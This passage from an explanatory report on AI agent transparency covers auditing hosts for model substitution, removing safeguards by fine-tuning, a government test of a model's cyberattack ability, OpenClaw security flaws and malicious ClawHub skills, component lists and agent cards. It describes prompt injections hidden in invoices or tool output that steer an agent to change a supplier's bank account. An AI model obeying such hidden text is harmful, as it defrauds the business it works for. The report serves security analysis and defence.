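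The weights also let outsiders test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed. They fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and then repeat the original safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states that fine-tuning can get around safeguards at very little cost. It also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

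An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests why such accidents happen. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. A statistical test detected a change in its continuations, often after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The experiment didn't measure safety, but it shows that training on one subject can alter behaviour on another. An accounting-software firm that fine-tunes a model on invoices should therefore repeat the prompt-injection tests afterwards. With a closed model, only the provider and those it grants private access can freely study how fine-tuning changes behaviour.

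### Checking which model a host runs

An agent developer that rents an open-weight model has to take the host's word for which model it is getting. Wu and colleagues describe the model's name as a claim without cryptographic proof. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a host can save money by substituting a smaller model, such as one with 8 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion. A host can also quantise the model, storing its weights less precisely so that they need less memory and computing power.

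Published weights let a customer run their own copy of a model and compare its answers with those from a company that hosts the model. In 2024 Gao and colleagues designed a test that needs only the text a host returns. They gave the same prompts to their own copy and to the host, about ten times each. Language models choose words partly at random, so even identical copies give different answers. The test therefore checks whether the host's answers differ from their own copy's answers by more than their own copy's answers differ from one another.

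To measure similarity, the researchers line up two answers and count the positions at which they have the same character. Call this count k. With r and r′ as two answers from the reference copy, and h and h′ as two from the host, the distance between the two sources is:

distance = average k(r, r′) + average k(h, h′) − 2 × average k(r, h)

The distance is close to zero when the two sources behave alike, and it grows when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble the other source's answers. A simulation then shows how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

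In trials with known alterations, such as quantisation, a version of the test that compared tokens (words or parts of words) caught the change a median of 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine companies. They accepted a match to the model at either full or half precision. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small model was about as far from Meta's published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

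A flag doesn't prove fraud, since a host may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings. But only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of them, Together AI, which disclosed that it quantised models, passed every test. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says the company learned nothing of the research before publication.

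*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without documenting where they get it. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The weights of the OpenAI and Google models are not published, so the researchers had to compare the resellers against the companies' own services. They describe their identification method as supporting evidence because its results are probabilistic and cannot establish a reseller's intent.

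A host could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, describes a test for this. The auditor runs the claimed model and scores how surprising each of the host's answers is, compared with a typical answer from that model. Honest hosts use different settings, often undocumented, which shift all the scores together. The test corrects for this shared shift and counts the answers that remain very surprising.

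With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. Adapted versions of two older tests, one of them from Gao and colleagues, never detected it. *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at each of 26 endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest. The researchers simulated the mixtures, so the study did not catch any real host cheating. At the 10% rate, *API-TAIL* also never detected an earlier Qwen model of the same size when the requests used ordinary user settings.

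Some of this difficulty comes from poor disclosure. The endpoint run by a model's own developer passed only because *API-TAIL* allowed for an adjustment that discourages repetition. If hosts published their settings, auditors could compare each host with a narrower range of honest behaviour and catch smaller substitutions. Model providers can help too. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a free tool for checking whether hosts run its models properly and provides scores from Moonshot's own service for comparison.

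A host that recognises a test of this kind can defeat it. Wu and colleagues describe a host that sends suspected test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using prompts that look like normal work. They should also repeat the test, since a pass covers only the period of the test.

### What the weights leave out

Whether the wholesaler's agent pays a fraudulent invoice depends mostly on things outside the weights, such as the developer's instructions, the tools the developer has connected, the mailbox the agent reads and the limit above which a clerk must approve a payment. Published harness code shows some of these, but only the deployer knows which permissions it has granted.

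The host tests are also narrow. Wu and colleagues' test covers only the text a model produces, and they warn that a host could pass it and still fail at tool calling. The invoice agent uses tool calling to edit a supplier's bank details.

Small faults at a host may also matter more to agents than to chatbots. Wu and colleagues compared seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models. How much a version differed from the reference had little detectable connection with its score on a set of difficult science questions. But when a version occasionally differed greatly, its success on multi-step computer tasks fell as the tasks involved more of the model's output. Seven versions are too few to settle the matter, though a plausible explanation is that each request an agent makes is another chance to get a bad answer.

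The wholesaler would have trouble running any of these tests because it sends invoices to a finished agent, whose harness adds its own instructions before anything reaches the model. The agent developer deals with the host directly and is much better placed to run them. A customer could ask for the model's exact version, the host's name, and the date and result of the latest host test.

### The dispute over security

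By April 2025, about 55% of the foundation models sold through hosting providers had open weights, according to the OECD. Whether open weights make people safer is disputed, and much of the disagreement is about control of the models after release.

A provider that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once or withdraw the model. If the weights are open, the provider can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. People who want to misuse an open model can also remove its safeguards. Licences offer weak protection, and Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military projects used Meta's models in breach of the licence. The OECD's web summary, *AI openness*, adds that attackers can study one model's weights to find ways to trick other models.

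Some of the best evidence for this concern comes from a government test of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI gave the model a simulated company network to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to the many companies that are small and poorly protected.

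Supporters of open weights can point to the same test. The best closed models reached 28.5 steps on average, and four closed models had already completed the attack. The OECD recommends assessing marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. By that measure, K3 may have added less than its score suggests. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. The OECD also warns that if each release becomes the baseline for the next, tolerance for harm can rise gradually without anyone deciding to accept more.

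Open weights have practical advantages for defenders. A hospital's security team can analyse confidential records on its own machines. It can also adapt the model to its work and keep using it if the original developer raises prices or shuts down. UK AISI / CAISI disabled the closed models' safeguards partly because the safeguards cause refusals. A defender who asks a hosted model about an attack may get the same refusals and cannot disable the safeguards.

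When a model's weights are public, an agent developer unhappy with its host could move to another and keep the same model. *API-TAIL* found 21 endpoints for one Qwen model on a single marketplace. The host tests are also evidence that outsiders can use published weights to check hosts, since most of the tests need the weights as a reference.

Neither side has good measurements of the overall effect. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that widespread catastrophic misuse had not occurred, but argued that this did not prove safety. For many agents, whether the weights are published also matters less than the two sides suggest. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice is attacking the deployed agent, and payment limits protect the wholesaler whether or not the model's weights are public.

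### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can try to reduce the danger before releasing the weights. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company left material related to cyberattacks out of the training to avoid advancing what freely available models can do.

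Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The earlier K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the release version solved 81%. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57-point gain. General training in programming probably accounts for much of the remaining skill, because finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it require similar knowledge.

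Leaving material out of the training data should be harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse, since someone who wants the missing skill has to supply the training examples. The modest drop in the score suggests that leaving material out also has a limited effect. Moonshot's disclosure was still unusually informative because it included the scores with and without the cuts. A reader who saw only the 81% could not tell what the precaution had achieved.

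Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until it released the weights, which it had promised to do on 4 November. With the weights, outsiders can run their own tests of the released model's hacking ability. They cannot repeat the comparison without the version that scored 90.5%, and they would need the training data to confirm what Moonshot left out.

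### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first offering it only through its own service, then letting approved researchers download it, and later publishing the weights if no serious problem appears. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding each step by the model's risks. Developers would publish the weights only if they had credible evidence that they had brought those risks under control, and they would need stronger evidence for a more capable model.

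The developer gives up some control at each step. It can end access to a hosted model at any time, but approved researchers who download the weights could leak them, and one leaked copy has much the same effect as a public release. Delay also disadvantages researchers and defenders who are not on the approved list.

Moonshot's releases already follow a short version of these stages. K3 was available as a hosted model from 16 July 2026, and the company planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have held the weights back. They called the results preliminary and ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In the eleven days between hosted access and the planned weight release, the testers had enough time to find that the safeguards did not stop attempted attacks, but there was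 little time to repair the safeguards and test them again.

A careful developer also has limited influence if its competitors release similar models. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, so anyone who wanted a more capable model than the trimmed Kimi could download it. Tiered release would need developers of comparable models to apply similar thresholds, and in 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for setting those thresholds.

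## Published code, prompts and component lists

Outsiders can use downloadable weights to study how a model responds to an invoice, but they need the harness code to learn what happens when the model then outputs a request to pay it. Some developers publish this code, and some also publish the instructions they give the model or a list of the product's components.

OpenClaw is probably the most closely examined open harness. It is a free assistant that runs on the user's computer, where it can read email, browse the web and run commands. Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment in Vienna. It became popular in early 2026 while its developers were still working on its security, and it attracted both researchers and criminals.

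### What harness code shows

Suppose the model generates a request to pay a supplier 8,200 euros, and payments above 5,000 need the clerk's approval. A reader of the harness code can check where that limit is. If the program compares the amount with the limit, hidden text in an invoice can't change the result. If the limit appears only in the model's instructions, a prompt injection may cause the model to ignore it. A vendor could truthfully describe either design as "requires approval above 5,000 euros".

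The code also shows what the agent logs, whether that includes passwords, and how invoice text reaches the model. As a precaution, a harness might label that text as external and block payments to any account whose number appears only there.

Many of the flaws that people find this way have little to do with AI. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* describes 15 flaws that his company's AI system found in OpenClaw early in 2026. In the most serious one, the phone-call extension checked callers against a list of approved numbers but accepted a blank number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. In another, OpenClaw was meant to run only approved commands, but an attacker could hide a second command inside quotation marks. Li and colleagues point to an attack that took over a user's agent after a single click without involving the model's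 behaviour, so safety tests of the model would have missed it, along with the two flaws above.

Harness code doesn't show how each customer has set up the agent. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin analysed 180 security issues from OpenClaw's public repository and 162 Reddit posts in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026). One post described a setup with an exposed control page, plaintext passwords, too little logging and no sandbox to limit what the agent could access.

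### Published system prompts

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude web and mobile apps on its documentation site, with dated entries for each model. Readers can see how the company wants Claude to answer and which kinds of request it should treat carefully, and they can compare versions to see what changed.

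These prompts don't apply to agents that other companies build on Claude. The prompts Anthropic published for Claude 4 in 2025 also left out the instructions for tools such as web search. Those instructions would be the most useful part of an agent's prompt, since they specify when and how the model should act.

The code of an open harness includes the prompt, but usually only as a template. Akhond and colleagues describe how OpenClaw can combine the user's request with earlier conversation, stored memory and the results of previous actions, so the model receives a different text each time.

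A system prompt also cannot enforce its instructions. If the invoice agent's prompt includes "never change a bank account without asking", the wholesaler learns that the developer thought of the risk, but would need the code or a test to find out whether anything stops the agent when the model does not follow the instruction.

### Matching the code to the running product

Published code helps a customer only if the developer built the customer's copy from it. The simplest way to match the two is a version tag, which ties a release number to one exact state of the code. For example, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) contains notes on the release with that number, and someone running that release can look for the code under the same number.

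Anyone can put a false number on a program, so developers also sign their releases. The developer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and users check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it matches the published code. In 2024 an attacker who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, put part of a backdoor in the release files but not in the public repository. The signatures on those files were valid because the attacker had signed them.

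Reproducible builds deal with this problem. A build turns source code into the finished program, and it is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same tools gets an identical file. Outsiders can then build the program themselves and compare hashes, as they can with model weights. Many builds fail this test for minor reasons, such as a tool that inserts the current time. A weaker alternative is for the build service to sign a statement naming the code it used, but users then have to trust the service.

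In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw reports that a second employee now shares the release work with Steinberger, and that the project scripts, gates and signs off each release. These are sensible internal checks, but outsiders would need a reproducible build to confirm that a release matches the published code.

None of these methods works for an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, because the customer never receives the program. The vendor could publish its harness code but run a modified version, change the prompt overnight, or test a different version on some customers. A customer might notice a change in behaviour but couldn't establish the cause. Some processors can sign a record of the software they have loaded, and Apple uses this to let iPhones check its AI servers before sending them data. Such records help customers only where the vendor has designed its service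 around them.

### A component list for the invoice agent

A component list, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM), is an inventory of what is in a piece of software. Customers can use it without reading the code, and other software can search it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes the general standard for these lists and updated it in July 2026 with partners in more than a dozen countries. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 fields. Eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer and hash. The other nine describe the list itself, including who made it and when.

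CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats for component lists, and both have added fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile, which covers a model's training, limitations and test results, and a separate profile for datasets. CycloneDX can list a model as a component with a model card attached. It can also list outside services and their web addresses, which suits an agent that uses remote tools.

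CISA's update added no fields specifically for AI, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed some on 12 May. Its voluntary minimum elements cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance, along with details of the list itself. The group also considered including the system's autonomy, which it thought could help in judging how much damage a compromise might do, but left it out, noting that countries may address autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. SPDX's AI profile has a field for autonomy, but the only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "no assertion". Neither the G7 elements nor the SPDX field would distinguish an agent that drafts payments from one that sends them.

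For the wholesaler, a useful list would look something like this:

| Component | What the list records | What the wholesaler still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, producer, host, and a hash of the weights if available | Whether the host really runs that version |
| Harness and its libraries | Version and hash of each package, including the packages that the PDF reader itself depends on | Whether the developer configured them safely |
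| Tool servers | Operator, web address and the data that the agent sends | How the operator's software behaves today |
| Installed skills | Name, publisher, version and a hash of every file | Whether the instructions in them are harmless |
| Data sources | Mailbox, supplier records and shared drive, and which way data flows | What an outsider has put in them |

Skills are add-ons that teach an agent a new task. As *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains, each OpenClaw skill has a definition file called SKILL.md. The file contains ordinary text that the agent reads and may act on. CISA allows component lists to leave out files that aren't code, so a list could meet CISA's minimum and still omit SKILL.md. But Li and colleagues argue that plain text works as code in an agent, since it steers which tools the model uses. The G7 elements also have no specific entry for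 skills or system prompts, though a developer could include them under other components.

Some entries in a component list will be blank. For example, an accounting-software firm that rents its model may have no weights to hash. CISA asks whoever makes the list to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. A customer can then ask the model provider for what the developer doesn't know, or ask the developer before buying why it is withholding information.

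### Using the list after a compromise

Suppose a security firm reports that someone has tampered with one version of a popular PDF reader, so that it sends copies of documents to a stranger. The wholesaler searches its component lists for the name and version, and finds that two agents use it: the invoice agent and a contract-summarising agent that the accounts department didn't know about. The wholesaler compares hashes to confirm that it has the tampered file, stops both agents and asks the developers for a clean version.

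The wholesaler then has to work out what the PDF reader could have taken. The data-source entries show that the PDF reader had access to invoices in one agent and contracts in the other. The wholesaler changes any passwords the PDF reader could have reached and checks activity records from the day the bad version was installed. Without the list, the wholesaler would first have to ask every software supplier whether its product contained the PDF reader, and some might take weeks to answer.

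A company can use its component list to rule out exposure to a flawed PDF reader only if the list is complete. CISA therefore asks for all components, including components of components. Suppliers can also publish advisories that software can match to the list, for example to say that a product contains a flawed library but never uses the flawed part.

A component list helps people find a security flaw only if somebody has already recognised the flaw. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) describes how researchers broke into OpenAI's community forum in July 2026 through an outdated image library. The library's developers had already repaired the fault, but nobody had treated the repair as a security fix, so the forum's software supplier hadn't included it. A component list would have shown the old version number, but there was no advisory to warn readers that it was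 unsafe.

### Tools that change after approval

A component list is least useful for tools that run on someone else's server. The wholesaler might approve a currency converter in March, and the converter's operator might replace the software in April without changing the name, web address or stated version. The list would still look correct, and the wholesaler couldn't detect the change by hashing the software because it has no copy of the file.

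A compromised tool can also do more harm than compromised ordinary software. Anthropic points out that the tool's output goes straight into the text the model reads, so it can carry a prompt injection. For example, a tampered currency converter could return an exchange rate followed by an instruction to change a supplier's bank account.

Hosted software changes often, and CISA warns that sending a new component list after each change could overwhelm both sides. It suggests that customers could instead fetch current snapshots automatically, which would help if the operator is honest. To guard against a dishonest or hacked operator, the harness can save the tool's description at approval and ask for a new approval if the description changes, but an attacker could change the tool without changing its description. Anthropic advises customers to try any tool from outside its reviewed directory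 in a sandbox before connecting it to real data. Even a reviewed tool can change later, so the wholesaler still needs to limit what the agent can do.

Files on the customer's own machine are much easier to control. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small firm recorded hashes for all 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages on its main agent computer. A daily scan checks the files against these hashes in about six seconds. In a test with ten planted cases, such as an extra line in a skill's instructions, the scan handled all ten correctly, while the firm's existing scanner missed most of them. The firm also waits 14 days before trusting a changed skill, unless someone gives a written reason to hurry. The delay gives others time to discover an attack, but it can also hold up security fixes. The scan won't flag a skill that was already malicious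 when the firm recorded its hash, because it only detects changes.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users share skills through a public marketplace called ClawHub. Around the start of February 2026, Koi Security (2026) checked all 2,857 skills there, found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), and linked 335 of them to a single campaign. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill.

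Most of these skills relied on tricking the user. A skill for summarising YouTube videos, for example, had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. Mac users had to paste a script into the command window. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners can't open.

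Other attackers hid their code better. Two skills for a betting site worked as advertised, but had a backdoor around line 180 that gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search. Another 29 skills in the main campaign had names similar to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped that name.

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a bad skill is so dangerous because OpenClaw gave skills the agent's own authority, so whoever wrote the skill could act through any account the agent was logged in to. A component list would have helped users find the bad skills after Koi Security published their names. It would have been less useful for spotting them beforehand, because in the main campaign the malware wasn't in the skill. Users fetched it from a web address controlled by the attackers, who could change what was there at any time.

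By 16 February, Koi Security had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 8%. VPN Central reports a higher count of 1,184 by 5 February, all from 12 accounts, and Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. The exact scale is uncertain because the researchers examined different sets of skills at different times, and Koi Security sells protection against this kind of attack. But they all found far too many malicious skills for users to install skills without checking them.

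OpenClaw responded by arranging for VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to scan skills before users install them, according to Digital Applied. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, about 460 of which were appeals from people whose skills automated scanning had wrongly marked as suspicious.

Misleading and malicious skills continued to appear. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reports that in June a security company found 23 skills on ClawHub with names that made them look official, but found no malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June and had removed all 23 by 19 June. Within a week, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

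### Whether publishing the code helped OpenClaw

OpenClaw's developers fixed many flaws in their own code over the same months. In January they changed the default so that strangers could contact an agent only after its user approved them. They patched all 15 flaws that Fort described. Later they moved passwords out of the agent's prompts and logs, and moved features from the core program into plugins so that attackers had less to attack. Plugins still need care because Li and colleagues found that they run with the same privileges as OpenClaw's central component.

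The security firm Trail of Bits then audited the project. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of them serious and none critical, with fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Some of the flaws showed how hard it is to enforce an agent's permissions. For example, an agent partway through a long task could keep using access its owner had withdrawn.

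Steinberger credits this progress to publication, writing that "being open is why we got safer quickly, in public". The evidence partly supports him. Fort's company could look for flaws without asking permission, and Koi Security could check every skill because ClawHub's files were public. Trail of Bits's work is weaker evidence because a company can also invite auditors to examine private code.

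Publication also brought a lot of useless work. Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports. It published 535 as genuine and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some reported the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it was designed to do that. AI tools make this worse because they produce plausible reports faster than volunteers can check them, but they also find real flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that engineers using AI models found hundreds of bugs across open-source projects in a week and submitted 64 proposed code changes.

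Publishing OpenClaw's code did little to protect its first users. Fort cites a count of more than 42,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, 93% of them open to attack through their default settings. People installed the agent much faster than anyone reviewed its code. Reviewers can also find a risky default and fail to persuade the developer to change it. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) summarises a report in The Register that the August release included a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and that the release stored passwords unencrypted.

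In February, twenty researchers published a study in which they attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objects that they had turned off the guardrails and ran the agents with wide access and no sandbox. That may be a fair criticism of the study's headlines, but OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so many ordinary users would also have run it without one. Outsiders can check this because the defaults are public.

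Nobody knows whether OpenClaw would have been safer as a closed product. It has 535 published reports, but a closed competitor with none may have had fewer people looking for problems. Akhond and colleagues found that developers had closed 137 of the 180 issues in their sample. They treat the issues as reports rather than proven vulnerabilities, and an issue can be closed without being fixed. Even so, customers considering a closed agent rarely have this much information.

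### Whether secrecy protects an agent

Attackers can search published code for flaws without alerting anyone. They can also study each fix to learn what was wrong in the previous version, then attack people who haven't updated. A developer that keeps its harness private avoids giving them this help.

Security engineers answer this argument with a principle from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can replace a stolen key in an afternoon, but replacing every machine takes years. The wholesaler's payment limit meets this standard. A fraudster who knows that payments above 5,000 euros need approval still can't approve one, although they may send invoices for 4,900. The wholesaler can counter this with a daily limit, which also works if the fraudster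 knows about it.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits less well where an agent relies on a model to recognise attacks. A filter that looks for suspicious text in invoices has no secret key, and it will miss some attacks. If the developer publishes the filter, a fraudster can run a copy and try thousands of versions of an invoice until one gets through. Without a copy, they would have to send each version to a real company, which might notice. If the agent has other limits that hold when the filter fails, the developer therefore has a reasonable case for keeping the filter's details private, though this argument doesn't extend to the approval code.

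Secrecy also protects less than it used to. A harness that runs on the customer's computer is usually delivered in a form that people can't easily read, but decompilation can turn it back into something like its source code. This used to take experts a long time, but by 2026 AI agents could do much of the work. An agent can write a guess at the source code, build it, compare the result with the original program and repeat until the two match. Even an imperfect reconstruction can show an attacker where the program checks permissions.

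Hosted agents are harder to copy because the program stays on the vendor's servers, but their code can still leak. The researchers who broke into OpenAI's forum then reached the company's private code through a separate flaw in its sign-in system. They used Claude to help write the attack on the forum, and the whole operation took about 72 hours. Developers should therefore plan for attackers to read their code eventually, even if they never publish it. A licence that forbids decompilation will only stop customers and independent researchers who respect it from reading the code.

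## Agent cards and system cards, and how much developers publish

Customers are more likely to read an agent's card than its source code, which few will read even when it is public. A card is a structured document that describes a model or an agent and usually reports how the developer tested it. Developers have had a format for cards since 2019, and each new type of card has covered something the previous one left out.

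### From model cards to agent cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short report that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model's purpose, its limitations, how well it performs and what data it was tested on. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Because it did only one thing, a few pages could cover most of what a user needed to know.

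A model card leaves out the software around the model, which matters much more once the model can act. System cards cover more of the product. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes them as summaries of a deployed system's risks, safeguards and performance, and cites OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4. But a model's developer can't describe the instructions, tools and approval steps that another company, such as an accounting-software firm, adds later.

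An agent card describes one particular agent. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts who deal with AI governance at large companies. The practitioners wanted something like a nutrition label, listing the agent's owner, its level of autonomy, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. They also wanted evidence of "least privilege", meaning that the agent can access only what it needs for its work.

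They made this last request because company agents usually run with the permissions of the employee who created them. One practitioner in healthcare explained that a colleague without access to patient records could reach them through an agent made by someone who had access. A card that listed only the agent's tools would not reveal this problem, so cards also have to state whose permissions the agent uses and who may give it tasks. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in showing demand for such cards.

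The name "agent card" can cause confusion because the A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, also uses it. An A2A agent card is a short file that lets other software find out what an agent offers. A customer who asks a vendor for an agent card should say which of the two they want.

### A card for the invoice agent

The most complete public template comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues filled in a card for each of 30 agents. Four of the template's 45 fields record the reasons an agent qualified for the Index, such as how often people search for it, and the other 41 fall into six categories. The table fills in these categories for the wholesaler's agent with invented answers.

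| Category | Fields | Subjects include | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product overview | 8 | Purpose, release date, price, customers | Reads supplier invoices and prepares payments; first released March 2026; for small and medium-sized businesses |
| Company and accountability | 8 | Legal entity, terms of use, safety policy, compliance standards | An accounting-software firm with an information-security certificate; no published AI safety policy |
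| Technical capabilities | 8 | Model, what the agent can read and change, memory, open parts | Rented model, exact version given; reads the mailbox and shared drive; edits supplier records and schedules payments; remembers earlier invoices; closed source |
| Autonomy and control | 5 | Autonomy level, approvals, activity display, stop button | Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale; the clerk approves payments above 5,000 euros and can stop the agent at any time |
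| Ecosystem interaction | 4 | Whether the agent identifies itself, supported standards, conduct on websites | Connects to tools through MCP; no statement on how it identifies itself to supplier portals |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | 8 | Guardrails, isolation, test results, known incidents | Code enforces the payment limit; any changed bank account needs approval; 6 of 300 test invoices with hidden instructions got past the safeguards; no outside tests found |

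The last row would probably help the wholesaler most. It shows that hidden instructions still work 2% of the time, so the wholesaler might ask what those six invoices made the agent do. If any of them changed a supplier's details, the wholesaler could require a phone call to the supplier before the clerk approves a new account number. The wholesaler could also ask about "No outside tests found" before it signs the contract.

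The accounting-software firm could complete most of this card, but it wouldn't know that the wholesaler had also connected a folder of payroll files. The wholesaler would have to add the data it has connected, the permissions it has granted and the name of the person in charge. The Index would not list this agent, because Staufer and colleagues left out agents that do only one kind of specialist work.

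The template also has no separate field for the harness's version. It records the date of the latest update only to the nearest month, which is too imprecise to identify the version of a harness that has more than two releases a day.

### Keeping a card up to date

Suppose the firm's next release raises the default approval limit from 5,000 to 10,000 euros. The card is now wrong, and a new customer who reads it will expect the clerk to review payments between those amounts, which the agent will make alone.

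Staufer and colleagues' sample card for Claude Code describes the product at the end of 2025, when users had to approve commands and file edits. Anthropic has since begun making its automated check the default, so the card no longer describes what many new users get.

Elsayed and Jones suggest that governance software could generate cards automatically. It would collect details of the agent's design and permissions from the platform the agent runs on, repeat the tests regularly and add the latest results. This should work well for facts that a program can look up, such as whether the agent can send email. The software can't work out that "process invoices" excludes signing a contract, so a person still has to write and review that part of the card. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor also has to make the settings available to the customer's governance software.

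### Policy Cards

Mavračić's solution, published in October 2025, is to make the document part of the running agent. His Policy Card is a machine-readable file of rules. Each rule specifies the actor, the action, the conditions, and whether to allow the action, deny it or pass it to a person.

His most detailed example is a payments agent at a bank. These are the main rules, slightly simplified:

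| Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, there is no sanctions match, the payee isn't new, and the amount is at most 2,000 |
| Pass to a person | The risk score is 0.70 or higher, the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000, the device isn't trusted, the location looks wrong, or there is a partial sanctions match |
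| Deny | The customer hasn't passed identity checks, there is a sanctions match, or the bank suspects tampering or an account used to launder money |

The card also lists what the agent must log for each decision, requires the bank to keep the logs for 90 days and sets a review every 14 days. Each version of the card has a number, and auditors can compare versions with ordinary software. If the program that blocks payments reads the same file as the auditor, the documented rules will always match the rules in force.

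This protection depends on which part of the system enforces the rules. Mavračić allows for separate software that checks each action, but he also describes agents that read their card and enforce the rules themselves. As with a payment limit, customers would need to know that a separate program enforces the card.

Precise rules can also leave gaps. A payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee with a low risk score is too large for the "allow" rule, and neither of the other two rules applies to it. Mavračić prints only some of the rules, so another may cover this case. But the automatic checks he describes for errors in a card don't look for missing cases, so a card should have a default action, preferably asking a person.

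The word "new" would be harder for the wholesaler to interpret. In the fraud described earlier, the supplier is familiar and only the bank account has changed. If the software identifies payees by name, it will treat the fraudster's account as an old one and allow payments of up to 2,000. If it identifies them by account number, it will catch the change, at least for larger payments. Readers can't tell which method it uses unless the card defines "new".

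A Policy Card states how an agent should behave, so readers also need test results. The bank's card sets a target that no more than 1% of payment attempts break the rules over 30 days. For a wholesaler that pays 300 invoices a month, that would allow three violations. Mavračić supplies a schema, a program for checking cards, and examples from banking, medicine and defence, but no results from a live deployment.

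### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative: a record that becomes invalid when the agent changes in an important way. The working draft, dated September 2026, comes from a group that includes staff of MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, and a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

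A Profile makes a claim about one deployment, meaning a particular agent as a particular company has set it up. The claim is that the agent works reliably inside a stated boundary, which Hsu and colleagues write as:

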